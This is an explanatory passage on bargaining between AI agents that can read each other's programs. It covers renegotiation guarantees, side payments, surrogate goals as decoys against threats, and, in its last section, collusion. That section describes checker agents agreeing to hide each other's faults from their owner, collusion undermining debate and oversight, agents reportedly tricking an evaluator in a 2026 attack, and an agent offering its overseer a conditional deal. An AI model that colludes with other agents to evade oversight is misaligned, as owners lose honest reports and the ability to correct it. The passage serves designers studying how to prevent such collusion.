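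The assistants still have to name the same replacement, and A might hold out for slot 1, which would repeat the original dispute on a smaller scale. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce the problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then picks from the overlap. Under their assumptions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it gets in any *efficient* outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each assistant. A can safely offer B a fallback worth 1. B could have had 1 by conceding slot 1, so the offer doesn't reward B for holding out.

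How much the guarantee helps depends on the game. In Chicken, it replaces a crash worth −9 with an outcome worth at least 1. In the base game, it is worthless because each player's worst efficient outcome, cooperating while the other defects, gives it −1, and either player can already get 0 by defecting.

The result also assumes that players can read each other's programs exactly and are sure that nobody will treat them more harshly for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's later agenda adds that agents may demand more if they expect renegotiation to limit the harm from incompatible demands, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks.

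In Chicken, for example, if both players know that a crash will now be worth 1, daring is never worse than swerving and is better whenever the other player swerves. Both may then always dare and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by swerving. The change is safe for any given pair of original programs, but the prospect of it can lead the players to choose worse programs. DiGiovanni suggests that each agent may need to make the same demands it would have made if it had known that the other would not take part. Researchers have not settled whether this condition is necessary, or how an agent could show that it has met the condition.

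Sauerberg and Oesterheld take another approach, which leaves the incentives unchanged. In their example, B has a third option in Chicken, conceding, which gives A 8 and B 0 whatever A does. B would never choose this voluntarily, because swerving always gives it more. But the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, and side payments let the players share it. They agree to play Chicken with tokens first, then to choose real acts and payments that move every payoff halfway towards 5. A crash is now worth −2 to each instead of −9, a payoff of 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. As before, daring is better only when the other player swerves with probability above 5/6, so neither player has a new reason to dare.

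This method assumes that players treat two games with the same strategic structure alike, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) sets out formally. It also needs some unused value to share. In the original game of Chicken, every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6, so side payments alone can't produce such an improvement. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements much more common but generally made it harder for the players to agree on one.

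*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal as a decoy. B could be made to care about a file of random digits and to give in to threats against it exactly as readily as to threats against the clinic. If wiping the file is slightly easier for C than attacking the clinic, C will threaten the file. B hands over the computing time as often as before, but if the two misjudge each other and C carries out its threat, no patient suffers.

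The decoy depends on inspection, because C has to verify that B really has this goal. B also has to choose the right strength for the goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a main obstacle, because one side or the other usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If B cares too little about the file, C will keep threatening the clinic, and if B cares too much, extortion becomes more profitable. DiGiovanni reports an argument that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. A developer's rule against changing objectives would help A rely on an old inspection of B, but it could also prevent B from adopting a decoy.

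### Agreements against outsiders

Two agents that trust each other can use that trust against somebody else. Suppose an owner has A and B check each other's work, and each finds a serious fault that it can report or keep quiet about. If keeping quiet counts as cooperating and the payoffs are those of the base game, both report. If A and B can read each other's programs, they can submit two copies of M or two DupocBots, which both keep quiet, and each gets 2. If the hidden faults reduce the owner's payoff by 10, the three of them together are 6 worse off than if both faults had been reported. Two selfish agents would still make this agreement, though two act-utilitarians would not.

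Duclaux and colleagues call it *collusion* when agents coordinate on an outcome they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the procedure they are working under. They are concerned with methods for controlling AI systems, such as debate, in which systems challenge each other's claims, and oversight, in which one system monitors another. These methods are much weaker if the systems agree not to expose each other.

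Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that AI agents worked together to trick the evaluator during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. This cooperation doesn't show that the agents relied on reading each other's code. Agents with the same objective don't need to enforce an agreement, and hiding their code from each other would not give them a reason to report each other.

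A designer can therefore decide which agents may inspect each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat the information each program receives as a design choice. The owner could read both A and B while preventing them from reading each other, which would restore the base game and give each a reason to report. But A and B would also lose a way to make harmless deals, such as exchanging a dataset for computing time. The owner might let them inspect each other when they trade but not when one is checking the other's work.

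Withholding code may not be enough to prevent unwanted cooperation between agents. Most of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when told their counterpart was very similar, without seeing any code. An owner could reduce this risk by using a checker built by another developer and not telling either agent which model it faces. The owner should also keep an AI overseer's code from the agents it monitors, because they could use the code to offer the overseer a conditional agreement.
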